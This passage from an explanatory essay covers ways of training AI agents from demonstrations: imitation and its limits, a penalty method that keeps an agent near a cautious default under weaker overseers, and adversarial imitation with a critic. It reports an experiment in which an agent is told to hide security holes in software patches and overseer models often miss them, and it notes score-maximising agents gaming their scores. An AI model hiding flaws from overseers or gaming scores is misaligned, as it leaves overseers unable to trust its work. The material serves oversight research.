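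Zhang's results don't show how much of the whole method's gain comes from grading the actions, because Zhang didn't train a student on the same demonstrations without the grading. An earlier experiment, with a smaller program and a different task, used repairs but no such grading, and successes rose from 102 to 112 out of 130, or 7.7 percentage points. Practice at recovering may therefore explain most of the improvement.

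Grading the steps also required information that many developers lack. The evaluator could read the simulator's record of where objects were and which ones touched. For the checkout repair, someone would have to know that the restarts were pointless, which the page's new speed doesn't show.

### Copying what the agent can't finish

Even a flawless demonstration can be bad to copy if the agent can reproduce only part of it. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano considers an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. This is attractive for safety because the AI wouldn't scheme to take over the world unless its user would. He thinks some common objections can be answered. For example, if the user is bad at the task, the AI could imitate a user who has help from another AI.

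His main objection is that people and machines have different abilities, so the closest available imitation may be useless. He imagines a person who can stack blocks in three seconds, but whose pile collapses 5% of the time. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can knock them over just as the person does.

| Robot's behaviour | Chance of doing what the person does | Best accuracy at telling them apart | Piles completed |
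|---|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always fails | 5% | 97.5% | 0% |

The middle columns follow from Christiano's numbers, assuming an observer sees one attempt, which is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. The robot that always fails imitates the person better by both measures. The user wants slow, successful stacking, which the person never demonstrates.

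The same harm can occur within a single plan. In the database move, an agent might copy the orders in the background as the expert does, but fail to correct those that changed during the copying. It could have finished the simpler plan of closing the shop first. But if a judge scores agents by how many steps match the expert's, an agent that gets stuck after six of the ten steps scores 60%, while the simpler plan may score close to zero.

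Christiano's first remedy is for the agent to go back to maximising something. It could work out what the person was trying to achieve and pursue that, or maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A rater who understands the purpose of stacking blocks would accept the slow robot. But this loses the main advantage of copying, because an agent that maximises a score may find ways to raise it that the person would never have used.

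His other remedy, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, changes the demonstration. Hugh, the overseer from his approval proposal, and Arthur, the AI, both attempt the task, and a second AI, Eva, guesses who did which. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur as far as he can while still always completing the task. In the block example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds, which gives the robot a success it can copy. The expert could likewise demonstrate a database move using only steps that the agent can carry out.

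This works only for tasks that Hugh and Arthur can do in much the same way. Christiano points out that if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no shared way of moving. Eva must also be able to tell success from failure. If Arthur is more capable than Hugh, the method limits him to what Hugh can do, so Christiano expects Hugh to need his own AI assistants.

### The price of staying close

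Instead of copying a trusted action, an agent can choose for itself and pay a penalty for departing from that action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* develops a method of this kind for an agent that may be more capable than its overseers. Several overseers score each action the agent is considering, and they also score a cautious default. The penalty for an action adds up how far each overseer's score for it is from that overseer's score for the default:

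Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here a₀ is the default and qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The agent has its own score for each action, U(s, a), and takes the action with the highest

U(s, a) − λ·Δ(s, a)

The overseers have no influence when λ is zero, and the agent always takes the default when λ is high enough. The following example uses three overseers and λ = 0.06.

| Action | Agent's score | Overseers' scores | Penalty Δ | Total |
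|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (default) | 0.20 | 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Buy a bigger server | 0.40 | 6, 7, 6 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Rewrite the slow database job | 0.80 | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0.26 |
| Rewrite it and hide a security hole | 0.80 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 0.26 |

The server beats the honest rewrite, even though every overseer rates the rewrite much better than doing nothing. This happens because the formula penalises a higher score as much as a lower one. Penalising only lower scores would let the honest rewrite through. But a harmful action that fooled the overseers into giving it high scores would also carry no penalty, so no value of λ could stop it.

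Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the method adjusts it after each decision:

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the decision did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 5%, one harmful decision raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. λ can't climb far above the level λ̄ at which the agent always takes the default, because from there on nothing does harm. After n decisions, the average loss is therefore at most

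α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/n

where λ₀ is the starting value. If λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 3 and η = 0.3, the harm rate can exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points after 100 decisions and 1.1 points after 1,000. The proof covers situations in any order, even one that an adversary has chosen, but it needs several assumptions:

- The default never does harm.
- The possible situations and actions are finite in number, and every action except the default carries some penalty.
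- λ starts no higher than λ̄ + η.
- The true loss is known after every decision.

One test used 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each problem, with different amounts of effort. About half of the most thorough patches contained a security hole that the experimenters had told the agent to hide. The overseers were ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each of which saw the patch and four random files. The default was the patch written with the least effort.

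For comparison, the last column shows how many problems would be solved without using the overseers, by choosing randomly between the thorough patch and the default, with the odds set to give the same share of security holes.

| Target α | Patches accepted with a hole | Problems solved | Solved by a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
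| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but limiting security holes to 5% halved the number of problems solved. The overseers' judgments added only about one point over choosing at random. Perfect overseers, who would accept the thorough patch whenever it was clean, would solve about 20% of the problems with no security holes, assuming that hiding a hole doesn't affect whether a patch works. Most of the loss therefore comes from the overseers' inability to tell good departures from bad ones.

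Reducing harm interfered less with scoring points in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure in which some choices break ethical rules, because doing well in that game seldom requires doing harm. Always taking the least harmful choice earned an average of 35.0 points. With a target of 15%, the agent earned 55.5, about the same as the 54.0 it earned without oversight, and its violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%.

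Outside an experiment, learning the true loss may be the hardest condition to meet. The experimenters knew which patches had holes because they had ordered them. If later checks found only half of the holes, the method would hold the detected rate near 5% while the true rate was near 10%. The paper also warns that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since an average loss can be low even if it includes one disaster.

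With a better default, such as a competent patch that an expert had vetted for each problem, the agent would solve more problems even at the most cautious setting. But the expert would then already have done most of the work.

### Learning the standard instead of the answers

Developers can also treat demonstrations as evidence of what good work is, and let the agent find its own way to produce it. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be close to the best possible. The agent then trains on that reward. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, apply the idea to language models through a game between an agent and a critic:

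1. The agent reads a question, reasons about it and writes an answer.
2. The critic sees that answer next to an expert's, without being told which is which. It picks the one it thinks is the expert's or calls a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the agent earns 1 if the critic picks the agent's. A tie earns each of them a fixed amount in between.
4. Training improves both. A single language model plays the two roles.

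Letting the critic call a tie matters most when the agent has nearly caught up, because otherwise the critic would have to guess and the agent would receive random rewards. In the best setting on one maths test, the critic received 0.55 for calling a tie, so this had a higher expected reward than guessing whenever the critic was less than 55% sure.

This resembles Christiano's game with Eva and Arthur, except that the expert doesn't adapt to the agent. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* warns that if Eva learns only from Arthur's current strategy, the two can cycle through the same strategies. Cai and colleagues have the critic keep practising on old answers. Without this practice, accuracy on that maths test fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with plain imitation.

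The next table gives results for Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the model must use arithmetic to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of general maths problems. For poetry, GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the expert's.

| Training | Countdown (1.5B model) | DeepMath (7B model) | Poems preferred to the expert's (7B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
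| Imitating expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Game with a critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Rewards from an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

Imitation slightly lowered the larger model's DeepMath score, though within the margin of error. It had also lowered one model's score in the *CARE* experiments. The expert answers in Cai and colleagues' data don't come with the reasoning behind them, so imitation teaches the model what to write but not how to work it out. In the game, the model can try any line of reasoning and keep whatever leads to an answer that passes for the expert's. On Countdown, it learned to try combinations, check them and back up when they failed.

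The trained critic was also useful without the expert's answers. Cai and colleagues had the smallest model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to choose among them in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%.

The method still depends on the quality of the demonstrations, because the critic is always rewarded for choosing the expert's answer. If the experts share a habit, such as never mentioning side effects, the critic can use it to identify their answers, and the agent earns more reward by copying it. If the agent's answers become recognisably better than the experts', the critic can tell them apart and the agent loses reward. Cai and colleagues' mathematical analysis implies the same limit, since training would ideally produce a model that gives each answer as often as the experts do.

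The experiments didn't reach that limit, since even the best poet lost to the expert three times out of four. They also don't show what happens when many of the demonstrations are wrong. The paper suggests highly upvoted answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange as a plentiful source of demonstrations, but some of those answers are wrong.

Christiano's blocks task is a problem here too. A critic that can see how long an attempt took will always recognise the slow robot, while a robot that fails can at least pass for the person when the person also fails. The game is safer on a maths problem with one right answer, because an agent that finds the answer matches the expert whatever method it used. When people can do a task well in many ways, the critic would have to look for the better answer instead of the expert's, and training it would require someone who knows which answer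 is better.
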